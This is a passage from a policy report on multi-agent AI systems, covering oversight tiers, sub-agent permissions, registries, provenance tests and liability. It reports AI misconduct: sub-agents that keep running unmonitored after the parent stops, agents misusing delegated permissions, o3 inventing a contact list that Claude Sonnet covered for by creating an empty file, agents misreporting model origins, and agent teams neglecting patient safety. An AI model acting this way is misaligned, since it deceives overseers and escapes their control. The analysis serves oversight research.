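- Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, and each controls only its own.
- In *open environments*, agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority.

An orchestrator with 1,000 sub-agents can therefore be in the lowest tier, while two agents that negotiate a price for different companies are in a higher one. Reid and colleagues count every running instance as an agent. But when a vendor runs an agent for a company, they count it as one agent that the vendor and the company deploy jointly, so the US laboratory that supplies P doesn't add another agent to the hiring case.

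A system can move up a tier without any change to its software. The company built its tool to handle applications from people. If applicants start using their own agents to apply and answer follow-up questions, the tool becomes part of a larger group of agents that the company does not govern.

### Sub-agents that outlive their task

Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down a parent agent but its sub-agents keep running unmonitored. A useful feature can lead to this. In Claude Code, a sub-agent can leave a command running after its own turn ends, and the harness notifies it when the command finishes. This helps with training runs that take hours, but if a similar system's orchestrator has stopped in the meantime, the sub-agent may resume with nothing to report to.

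Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal down to its sub-agents. As a backstop, they suggest time limits on each agent and caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use. These measures depend on someone treating the parent and its sub-agents as a group, because a time limit on the parent alone does not stop an orphaned sub-agent.

An orphaned sub-agent has its own history and credentials and no parent to direct it, so it resembles a separate agent. But if a company could avoid responsibility for a sub-agent by shutting down its parent, the company would have a reason to be careless. An orphan should therefore stay in the same group for oversight, even though an investigator would list it separately.

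### What sub-agents are able to do

A parent's permissions matter for counting systems because its sub-agents may hold all, some or none of them. Chen, Jing and colleagues measured this for the programming agents Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI in *AuthorityLens* (September 2026). They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. For each of 13 configurations, they identified the smallest groups of participants that could bring about each outcome. A participant can be the user, the main agent, a sub-agent or an AI reviewer.

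They use three measures. *System Authority* is the share of the 599 outcomes that some group can achieve. *Authority Separation* is the average number of participants that those outcomes require. *Principal Authority* measures one participant p:

a(p) = (1/599) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest group that includes p and can bring about outcome x, and in which every member is needed. An outcome that p can achieve alone adds 1, one that needs a second participant adds 1/2, and one that p cannot help with adds nothing. In the Codex setting that asks for approval, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only with the user, so its score is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764.

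| Configuration | Main agent | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 0.896 | 0.896 for all four kinds |
| Gemini CLI, default | 0.527 | Generalist 0.527, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0.000 |

A sub-agent's name is a poor guide to its authority. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent is for looking through code, but it can run commands, so it can achieve every outcome that the main agent can. By contrast, Gemini's Investigator can only read files.

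Chen and colleagues distinguish *replication*, in which a new agent can do alone what the main agent can, from *separation*, in which the new agent's participation becomes necessary. Adding a sub-agent in Codex is replication and leaves the main agent's score unchanged. Adding an AI reviewer to Gemini's most permissive setting is separation and lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

These scores measure what each participant could do, regardless of how likely it is to do it, and they weight all 599 outcomes equally. They also give full credit to a reviewer who approves everything. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts, so the user's approval in Codex is probably a weaker check than the score suggests.

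Replication is a reason to count the group as one for some purposes. Twenty more Codex assistants can't achieve any outcome that the first couldn't, but they do make it more likely that at least one makes a mistake. Suppose each of the 21 agents has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong file during a job, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake is then 1 − 0.99^21, or 19%. If a reviewer had to approve each deletion and caught nine in ten mistakes, the chance would be 2%. Agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the 19% is probably too high, but when one agent makes a mistake, several others may make it too.

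A company also cannot check only the parent's permissions and assume that the sub-agents have no more. In Claude Code, a developer can connect a sub-agent to an outside service that the parent cannot use. Reid and colleagues also warn of the *confused deputy*, an agent that uses its permission for another agent that lacks it, assuming that someone has authorised the request. They recommend narrowing permissions at each step of delegation and checking again before each sensitive action. A company therefore has to review the permissions of every kind of sub-agent and the requests that pass between them.

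### Does testing one agent certify the group?

A model that a laboratory has tested carefully as a single agent may be less safe when a company runs it as a team of agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on the same model, using Claude and GPT models on ten consulting tasks and two programming tasks. On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics.

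Some of the difference came from refusals. A single agent that refused a consulting task produced no proposal, but when one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and still scored 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every refusal. Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", though they do not claim that every model shows this gap.

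Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the cause. They compared one programming agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These goals conflict. In a test set of 100 patients with 28 cases, catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

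The team's software caught a smaller share of the cases than the single agent's when the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview (59 percentage points lower), Opus 4.7 (36) or Opus 4.6 (35). The gap was one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. On another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at three points, and was 12 to 17 points with the other models. A company could not have predicted either result from the model's general ability or from the other task.

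Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced it to four points, so they account for 84% of the gap.

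That figure alone does not prove the cause, because runs that were going well for other reasons might also have included more testing. The researchers' changes to the team make the explanation more convincing. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, raised the score by 26 points. Adding a written safety document from the manager raised it by 32. Group chat and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

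The evidence is weaker for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The experiments also used only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice between conflicting goals as the correct one. That assumption is easy to accept when a missed case is fatal, but it would be harder to accept in hiring, where a single agent's balance between speed and fairness may not be the right standard.

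Still, the results are enough to show that testing one agent does not certify the group, and that testing one group does not certify another. When the researchers appointed a safety lead, the score changed by 26 points even though the model and the task stayed the same. Tests should therefore cover the team together with its roles and instructions.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are difficult because the agents and the links between them change in use, the cost rises steeply with the number of agents, and repeated runs give different results. An orchestrator that designs a new team for each task may never use the tested team again. A tester could instead let the orchestrator form its own teams across many tasks, and require every team to have a safety lead.

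### The case for one tree

An orchestrator, its sub-agents and any sub-agents they start form a tree. The simplest reason to treat the tree as one system is that it works on one task for one person or company, and its results come back to one place. The user usually doesn't choose the sub-agents or talk to them.

A second reason is that, as mentioned under the goals test, an agent could get round a spending limit by starting sub-agents. A separate limit for each agent would also be arbitrary. Codex has an experimental mode that starts one sub-agent for each spreadsheet row, so a company that summarised 1,000 applications one day and 400 the next would have a total limit 2.5 times as high on the first day.

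Some violations also result from the combined actions of several branches. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both stay within their permissions, but the exchange can combine information that the bank has to keep separate. Only someone who can see both agents' actions would notice. The example is hypothetical, and two of the researchers work for the company Kyvvu, but banks already have to prevent the same problem among their human staff.

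One objection is that a tree can grow without limit. If an orchestrator delegates to another company's agent, which delegates to a third, a rule that follows every link could end up treating agents from many companies as one system. Another is that a single verdict on the whole tree can be too crude. For example, if one of 1,000 workers misreads a CV, that alone is not a reason to shut down the other 999.

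### The case for separate branches

Branches can run on different models, hold different permissions and belong to different vendors. If researchers find a flaw in one model, the branches that use it need checking first. A sub-agent that can only read files should get lighter checks than one that can delete them, and counting it separately rewards developers for limiting it. When another company runs a branch, only that company can repair it.

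These differences can be smaller than they look. AuthorityLens found that sub-agents with different roles in OpenCode can have identical authority. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Mistakes can also spread between models from different vendors. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Instead of pointing out that the list did not exist, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with its name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for the contacts. An investigator who examined only one vendor's agents would have found only part of the cause.

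The best boundary for a tree of agents is the point where the organisation in charge loses the power to inspect, restrict and stop them. The agents inside it count as one system for limits and safety tests, with separate records for each branch. An agent that someone else runs is outside. A company could exploit this by handing the riskiest step to an outside agent, so the delegation should count as the tree's action, including what its agents sent, to whom, and what they did with the answer. Who pays if the outside agent causes harm is a matter for liability law.

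### A definition that requires several agents

Some official descriptions define agentic AI partly by the number of agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI" and uses "agentic AI" only for an orchestrator that coordinates several sub-agents. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this technically inaccurate because a single system that pursues a goal with tools is already agentic.

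They are right about the definition. If a legal duty applied only to agentic AI in this narrow sense, a developer could escape it by giving all the work to one agent that had the same tools and did the same things. The Supervisor has a point about risk, however, since teams can behave worse than single agents. A rule could require extra tests for teams without exempting single agents from everything else. The dispute has little legal effect for now because, according to Osmond and Jego, there is no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI.

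### The 20 sub-agents

Although 12 of the 20 sub-agents in the hiring case ran on P and eight on Q, all 20 belong to one tree because the company could have inspected, restricted or stopped any of them. The European Commission's draft rule on combined systems supports the same conclusion, because the agents' linked actions served a high-risk purpose.

Agents in the same tree could have different permissions. Suppose the company lists ten sensitive outcomes. The orchestrator and the 12 sub-agents on P can each achieve eight of them without approval, but need staff approval for the other two, deleting past applications and emailing applicants. By the AuthorityLens formula, each scores (8 + 2/2)/10 = 0.9. If the eight sub-agents on Q can only read CVs and past decisions, each scores 0.2. Before relying on the 0.2, the company should check whether those sub-agents can also run commands, since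 that would make them much more powerful than their role suggests.

| Purpose | Unit | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting spending or compute | the whole tree | one budget for 21 agents |
| Testing safety | the tree with its roles | one test of the team and what it builds |
| Reviewing permissions | each kind of agent | two kinds, scoring 0.9 and 0.2 |
| Looking for a flaw in Q | each model | eight sub-agents |
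| Tracing a mistake | each instance | 21 separate logs |

Diffusion of responsibility is a danger here. One sub-agent might clean up the CVs, another write the ranking instructions and a third check the file formats. Each could do its job correctly while nobody compared how the finished tool treats applicants with and without a career break. The company could require the orchestrator to make one sub-agent responsible for that comparison, with permission to change any part of the tool. The experiments on safety leads suggest this would help, although P may not respond as the Claude models did.

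The count would change if the orchestrator had also asked a recruitment agency's agent to check references. The company could not read that agent's logs or shut it down, so that agent would count as separate, and any sub-agents it started would belong to the agency's tree. The company would still need a record of which applicants' details it sent to the agency and whether the replies affected their ranking.

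## What a registry should list

The hiring company's 21 agents counted as anything from one unit, for a shared budget, to 21, for separate logs. A public register needs a fixed unit, because providers have to know when to file an entry and what it should describe. Existing registers each use one kind of unit. The EU's database lists systems, China's internet regulator lists services, and Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, lists uploads.

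### One entry per system: the EU database

Under Article 49 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system with a use listed in Annex III must register it in an EU database before putting it on the market or into service. The European Commission runs the database under Article 71, and the public will be able to search most of it. A public authority that uses someone else's high-risk system must also register its use, but a private employer does not have to.

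The provider enters its name, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the countries where the system is available and whether it is still in use. The Act does not require the provider to name the underlying model or any earlier system that the new one replaces. If researchers found a flaw in Q, a regulator could not rely on the database to find the hiring tools built on Q.

The Act does not settle whether a provider should edit a system's entry after a substantial modification or add a second one. The provider has to keep the entry up to date, which suggests editing it, but the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, which suggests a second entry. A second entry would be better because an edited one might describe only the current version, and an applicant whom a hiring tool rejected in March needs a description of the March version.

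If someone other than the provider modifies a system, the registry should have two entries, because the modifier becomes the provider of its own version. The retailer that adapted a vendor's recruitment tool to judge promotions would register the altered tool, and the vendor's entry would stay the same. Nothing would link the two entries, and the vendor could not add a link itself, because the retailer has no direct duty to tell it about the change. An extra field for the entry number of the system that the provider modified would solve this.

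General-purpose systems are harder to register. Schnurr notes that they have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later use with, and usually no registry entry. In his example, a university's lecturers use a chat assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand against those solutions. It is unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk use. If it is, the university would have to register as the provider of a tool it regards as a software subscription.

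### One entry per service: China's filing

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An app that directly calls a model already on file has the lighter requirement of registering with the regulator's local office. The app must then display the model's name and filing number.

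This provides the link that the EU database lacks. Someone who learns of a fault in a filed model can identify the apps that run on it, even though other companies own those apps.

The lighter route is for apps that call a filed model without modifying it. A company that fine-tuned the model first would presumably need its own filing, which makes sense because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that the original assessment covered. The rules do not cover tools that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese employer with the same hiring tool would probably not need to file under them.

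### One page per upload: Hugging Face

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and each upload gets its own page. The page can list a base model and whether the upload is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a copy with rounded weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these links to map families among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, and some families were nearly 40 generations deep.

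One study measured how alike related models are by comparing the words in their metadata, giving more weight to rarer words. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite result, so people who fine-tune models seem to make similar changes. The comparison covers what people wrote about the models, not how the models behave.

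The information on a page often gets worse from one generation to the next. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs, 15% of the children had a different licence from the parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires developers to pass its terms on, but when a child's licence differs, it is most often MIT or Apache 2.0, which don't include those terms. A parent's description is about twice as long as its child's on average, and software wrote some or all of the description for about 30% of derived models. The page for Q2 might therefore offer terms that the stranger had no right to offer, and include little information about how the stranger made Q2.

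A newer count comes from Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. On 3 February 2026 they found 2,556,240 models, of which 750,495, or 29%, had a usable link to a parent. After removing faulty links, they sorted the network by type:

| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Copies with rounded weights | 124,908 |
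| Base models | 61,386 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

The number of pages is therefore a poor estimate of the number of models. The largest group is adapters, which are only components, and a register of models could list the rounded copies under their originals.

A registry with one entry per family would be too coarse. Wei and colleagues found 29,362 separate groups, but the largest contained 299,490 models, 44% of the network. Models with several parents had linked families that began separately, including those of Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B.

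### How to test for an undeclared parent

Both studies rely on what uploaders declare, which Hugging Face does not verify. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models had no documented parentage. It also describes a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

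A statistical provenance test looks for a trace that an unrelated model would have only by chance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their data, and a model memorizes passages from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. To test whether Q1 descends from Q, Q's publisher measures how well Q1 predicts a large sample of passages from Q's training data. If Q1 descends from Q, it will tend to predict the later passages better. Because the order was random, the publisher can calculate the probability that an unrelated model would show such a strong pattern by chance.

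Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether more than 40 fine-tunes of open models could be traced to their base models. They checked whether the likelihoods each fine-tune gave to its base model's training examples correlated with the order of those examples in training. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. But the test requires a record of the training order, which outsiders rarely have.

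In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) describe a method that anyone with the parent's weights can use to check whether a suspect model shares the parent's mistakes. The tester selects 40 questions, from a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions, that the parent reliably gets wrong by giving answers an unrelated model seldom gives. The tester then counts how often the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model matched on 10.

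They tested the method on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8% of the related pairs. None of four earlier methods identified more than 19.4%, although the best of them reached 81.6% when every model received the questions in the same plain format.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is a problem for a register that tests every model. Suppose the register tests 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from Q. It would flag 88 of those 100 and wrongly flag 99 others, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. A flag is a reason to ask a company for its records, but it isn't enough to accuse the company. The inspector also has to be able to query the model directly. The hiring tool returns only a ranking, so the company would have to provide access to Q3.

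### Merged and distilled models

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares models' weights instead of their answers. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's files, while a full download of a model with 7 billion weights is about 15 gigabytes. In tests on 13 models with known origins, it picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, but with so few comparisons, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

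The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. In the earlier example with only three weights, Q3 differs from Q by (0.2, 0.3, 0). Q1 differs from Q by (0.4, 0, −0.2), and Q2 by (0, 0.6, 0.2). The only mixture that fits is half of each difference:

0.5 × (0.4, 0, −0.2) + 0.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.2) = (0.2, 0.3, 0)

Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on a real merge whose author had published the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated them at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 but still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents had been fine-tuned in nearly the same direction.

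The method works only if the inspector can name the right candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of one model, the calculation assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. In the hiring case, the company could delete Q1 after the merge because the tool no longer needs it. An inspector with only Q, Q2 and Q3 could not then reliably recover the recipe, so a registry should record intermediate models as well as the finished one.

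Another approach produces a list of likely ancestors. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of candidates and repeatedly remove the one most similar to the suspect model, until the rest are about equally different from it. The removed models form the list. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. The tests used chains of small models, each derived from the one before, so the result may not hold for merged models.

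Distillation is much harder to detect. Comparing weights cannot connect S to P, because S contains none of P's weights. The shared-mistakes method would not reliably connect them either. The distilled models in its test set had started from the parent's weights and then learned from another model's answers, so a match identified the starting model, not the teacher. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested another method of comparing answers, which did not consistently rank students above unrelated models.

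A developer can prepare for this by planting a recognisable pattern in its model's answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a pattern tied to school maths problems. When these problems made up 5% of a student's training questions, the student showed the pattern on 57 of 100 test questions, and 22 would have been enough to establish ownership. With no maths in the training data, it showed the pattern on none. S learned only from CV summaries, so it would probably not pick up a pattern that P's laboratory had planted in maths answers. The most dependable evidence of which model taught S is a record made during training.

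### Identifiers for models, instances and principals

In their 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. The identifier would lead to information about the instance, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. They compared this to aircraft, where an identifier can pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s.

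Suppose one of the hiring company's sub-agents emails an applicant's former employer to check a reference. The email could carry an identifier for the model, the instance or the *principal*, meaning the person or company the agent acts for.

| Identifier | What the former employer can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model (P) | which known flaws to expect | who sent the email, since many companies use P |
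| Instance (one sub-agent) | which log covers the exchange | who is responsible, unless the identifier leads to a name |
| Principal (the company) | who is responsible for the email | which of the 21 agents wrote it |

An instance identifier is the most useful kind if it also leads to the model and the principal. With only the principal's identifier, an investigator would have 21 logs to search. The principal could also be a company created for the purpose, as in Arbel and colleagues' proposal for a corporate registry of "A-corps".

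Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an AI could have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people. By that standard, the sub-agent that checks references needs an identifier, but a sub-agent that only tidies an internal spreadsheet does not.

### Standards work in November 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, held its 127th meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. The digital-identity consultant Heather Flanagan writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that identifying AI agents was a recurring theme there. Two working groups held a joint session on it. One maintains OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar, for example, without sharing their password. The other, WIMSE, works on identifying programs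 that run across several systems.

Participants in the session discussed whether an OAuth identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running instance of it, which engineers have not always distinguished carefully. Flanagan applies the question to an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what a service dealing with the sub-agent needs to know. The service may need only proof that the sub-agent has permission to act, which does not always require the name of the person who gave that permission.

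There is no agreed standard yet. The OAuth group held a series of meetings from September on whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) stresses that the proposals discussed there are not accepted standards. Two of the competing proposals share the name AAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). Dick Hardt's version now feeds into work at another standards body, the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The WIMSE group is working on a further design, the AI Identity Management System.

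Work on tracing what agents do was at an even earlier stage. The IETF's session on it, AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), was a preliminary meeting, not a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions and set aside 30 minutes to discuss what the work should cover.

### AULA: an entry for every new agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more demanding scheme in November, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each agent would have an entry in an independent legal register that ties it to at least one identified person or company. Machine-readable contracts would define what the agent may do. A program would check each act the contracts cover before it goes ahead, and could allow it, refuse it, forward it or refer it to a human.

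Creating another agent is one of these acts, and the program allows it only if the new agent gets its own entry, listed as a child of its creator's entry. The new agent's permissions cannot exceed its creator's. The responsible company decides in advance how many agents its agent may create, how many layers deep they may go, for what purpose and on which models. A sub-agent's registration ends when the sub-agent finishes its task.

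If the hiring company allows 20 sub-agents, one layer deep, on P and Q only, the program would refuse a twenty-first sub-agent and any request from a sub-agent to start its own helper. AULA also allows limits on the whole group, such as a single budget for all 21 agents.

Blycha and colleagues base this on an old rule of agency law that a human agent generally may not delegate a task without the principal's permission. The rule does not apply to AI agents, but they argue that the reason for it may apply even more strongly, because an AI agent can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them. Under AULA, the principal gives permission before any sub-agent exists.

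The design would also help with orphaned sub-agents. A sub-agent's credentials derive from its parent's, so cancelling the orchestrator's credentials would disable all its sub-agents, including any the company had forgotten.

AULA cannot stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own hardware without registering it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this and rely partly on banks, airlines and other businesses refusing to deal with unregistered agents. That might stop an agent that needs to buy something, but it would not have stopped the hiring agent from making Q3, which needed only a free download and the company's own computers. The benefit is also unproven, because the simulations meant to measure it are still to come.

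A more basic gap is that the rule on creation covers only agents. Q3 and S are what remained after the job, but neither chooses its own actions, so the agent could probably have made both without creating a child entry. The company could still register them as AI systems, but only if it knew about them.

### Should a register list short-lived sub-agents?

The main reason to list sub-agents is to preserve evidence, because their transcripts may be gone by the time a rejected applicant complains. An entry made when a sub-agent is created would at least show that it existed, which model it ran on and who was responsible for it. If the register listed 20 sub-agents and the company produced only 19 logs, an investigator would also know that one was missing.

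The main drawback of listing every agent is the number of entries. If 10,000 companies each ran one Claude Code workflow a day with the maximum of 1,000 agents, the registry would gain 10 million entries daily, over three times as many as the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in July 2026. Software could create and store these entries cheaply, but they would make the entries that matter to the public, such as the one for Q3, harder to find.

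The privacy objection is strongest when the principal is a private individual. Flanagan imagines someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this information. If every sub-agent's entry named the same person, anyone who could search the register might be able to work out the rest. A company's entries could also expose people. If the hiring orchestrator started one sub-agent per applicant and each entry described its task, the register would show who had applied.

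It is better to keep most sub-agents out of the public register. The company could record them in a private log that courts and regulators can inspect, and the public entry could state who holds the log. The company could alter the log after a complaint. To make any change detectable, it could lodge a *checksum* with the register at the end of each job. This is a short code computed from the log, and it would no longer match if anyone altered the log. It adds one line to the register per job, however many sub-agents took part, and reveals nothing about their tasks. It does not prove that the log was complete in the first place.

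Some sub-agents should still have their own entries. Those that keep running after the job ends need one because they may be unsupervised, and those that make payments or enter into agreements need one so that outsiders know whom they are dealing with. For private individuals, the registry could give each service a different identifier and let only a court link the identifiers.

### Entries for the hiring tool

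| Scheme | Entries in the hiring case |
|---|---|
| EU database | one for Q3 and S together, with the company as provider |
| China's filing, if it applied | none while the tool is internal |
| Hugging Face | Q and Q2; also Q1, Q3 and S if the company uploaded them |
| Identifier per model | six |
| Identifier per instance | 21 during the job, then one for each running copy of Q3 or S |
| Identifier per principal | one, for the company |
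| AULA | 21: the orchestrator and its 20 child entries |

Even the single EU entry might never appear, because the grace period for systems already in service could cover the tool. None of the schemes would reliably record that S learned from P. A Hugging Face page has a field for the base model that supplied the weights, but the company would have to mention P in the description.

A useful entry would need only a few more lines than the EU already requires. It would give checksums for Q3 and S, name Q and Q2 as sources of Q3's weights, and name P as the source of S's training answers. It would also state what model S started from, which earlier entry, if any, it replaces, and who holds the agents' log. The hiring agent had all this information when it finished the job, so the company could have told it to draft the entry. An inspector should still check some entries against the weights,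 because agents can misreport a model's origin, as some did in PostTrainBench.

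## Who is liable for what a derived system does

A complete register entry would show a rejected applicant which models went into Q3. To get compensation, she also needs a person or company that is legally responsible for her loss, and enough proof to satisfy a court. Liability law starts from the injury, so a company can be liable for a derived model far below every compute threshold.

### Defective products in the EU

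The newest law on this, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, which lawyers disputed under the 1985 directive this one replaces.

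The new directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. EU countries have until 9 December to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company and has to use the existing national rules.

The directive will not help most rejected applicants. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely professional, and the loss of private data. It does not cover a lost job, and according to the preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression could try to claim. The hiring company would count as Q3's manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. But the applicant would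 have to persuade a court that a ranking tool was unsafe, not merely unfair.

Derived models can also end up in products that injure people. Suppose a logistics firm buys a warehouse robot whose controller was fine-tuned from Q. The firm's AI agent fine-tunes the controller again on footage from the warehouse, and the robot then hits a visitor and breaks her arm.

The robot's maker is liable if the robot was defective when sold, even if a faulty component caused the defect. Q's publisher is also liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in Q made the robot defective. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a hobbyist who publishes Q, but perhaps not a company that publishes it to attract customers.

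The directive treats the logistics firm as the manufacturer if the firm substantially modified the robot outside the maker's control and then put it into service. It takes its test for a substantial modification from product-safety rules such as the AI Act's. Where those rules set no threshold, it applies almost the same conditions on unforeseen changes and increased risk as the Blue Guide. The amount of compute doesn't matter, so a $500 fine-tune could count as a substantial modification.

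A modification is within the maker's control if the maker carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A robot maker that invites customers to retrain the controller therefore remains liable for defects that the retraining causes. If the maker forbids retraining, a customer that retrains the controller anyway is liable for those defects instead.

This definition works badly for open-weight models. Q's licence lets anyone modify Q, so on a literal reading its publisher has authorised every fine-tune anyone makes. Requiring consent to a particular change would be more sensible, because the publisher can't inspect or refuse changes it never hears about.

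A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is easy to show if the defect is in a robot's wheels but hard if it is in the controller, because fine-tuning changes practically every weight. The modifier's best evidence would be a test showing that the old controller made the same mistake in the same situation, but it can run that test only if it kept the old weights.

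A court must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Suppose the robot's maker retrains every controller each night. Normally a manufacturer can argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates within its control. The maker could still argue that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Research since 2025 on emergent misalignment weakens this defence for narrow fine-tuning, and countries may abolish it for some products.

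The directive can also make a company liable for a product that nobody has altered. In the earlier hospital example, one vendor recalibrated its risk score, and another vendor's alarm system then waited longer to alert a nurse. If the alarm vendor should have expected the scores to change, its system could be defective.

If several companies are liable for the broken arm, the visitor can claim the whole amount from any of them. The one that pays can try to recover a share from the others. The visitor has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The company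 can rebut these presumptions.

### Negligence, products and agency in US law

The US has no equivalent federal statute, so most claims rest on state law and older federal laws. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI disrupts traditional liability law less than people assume.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that it may become the main basis for claims over agents because it is flexible. A court could ask, for example, whether a company took care in choosing its vendor. Blycha and colleagues point out that an agent's unpredictability is a poor defence, because the kind of harm has to be foreseeable but not the exact way it happens. An employer need not have foreseen that its agent would merge in a stranger's model. It is enough that unfair rejections by automated screening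 were foreseeable.

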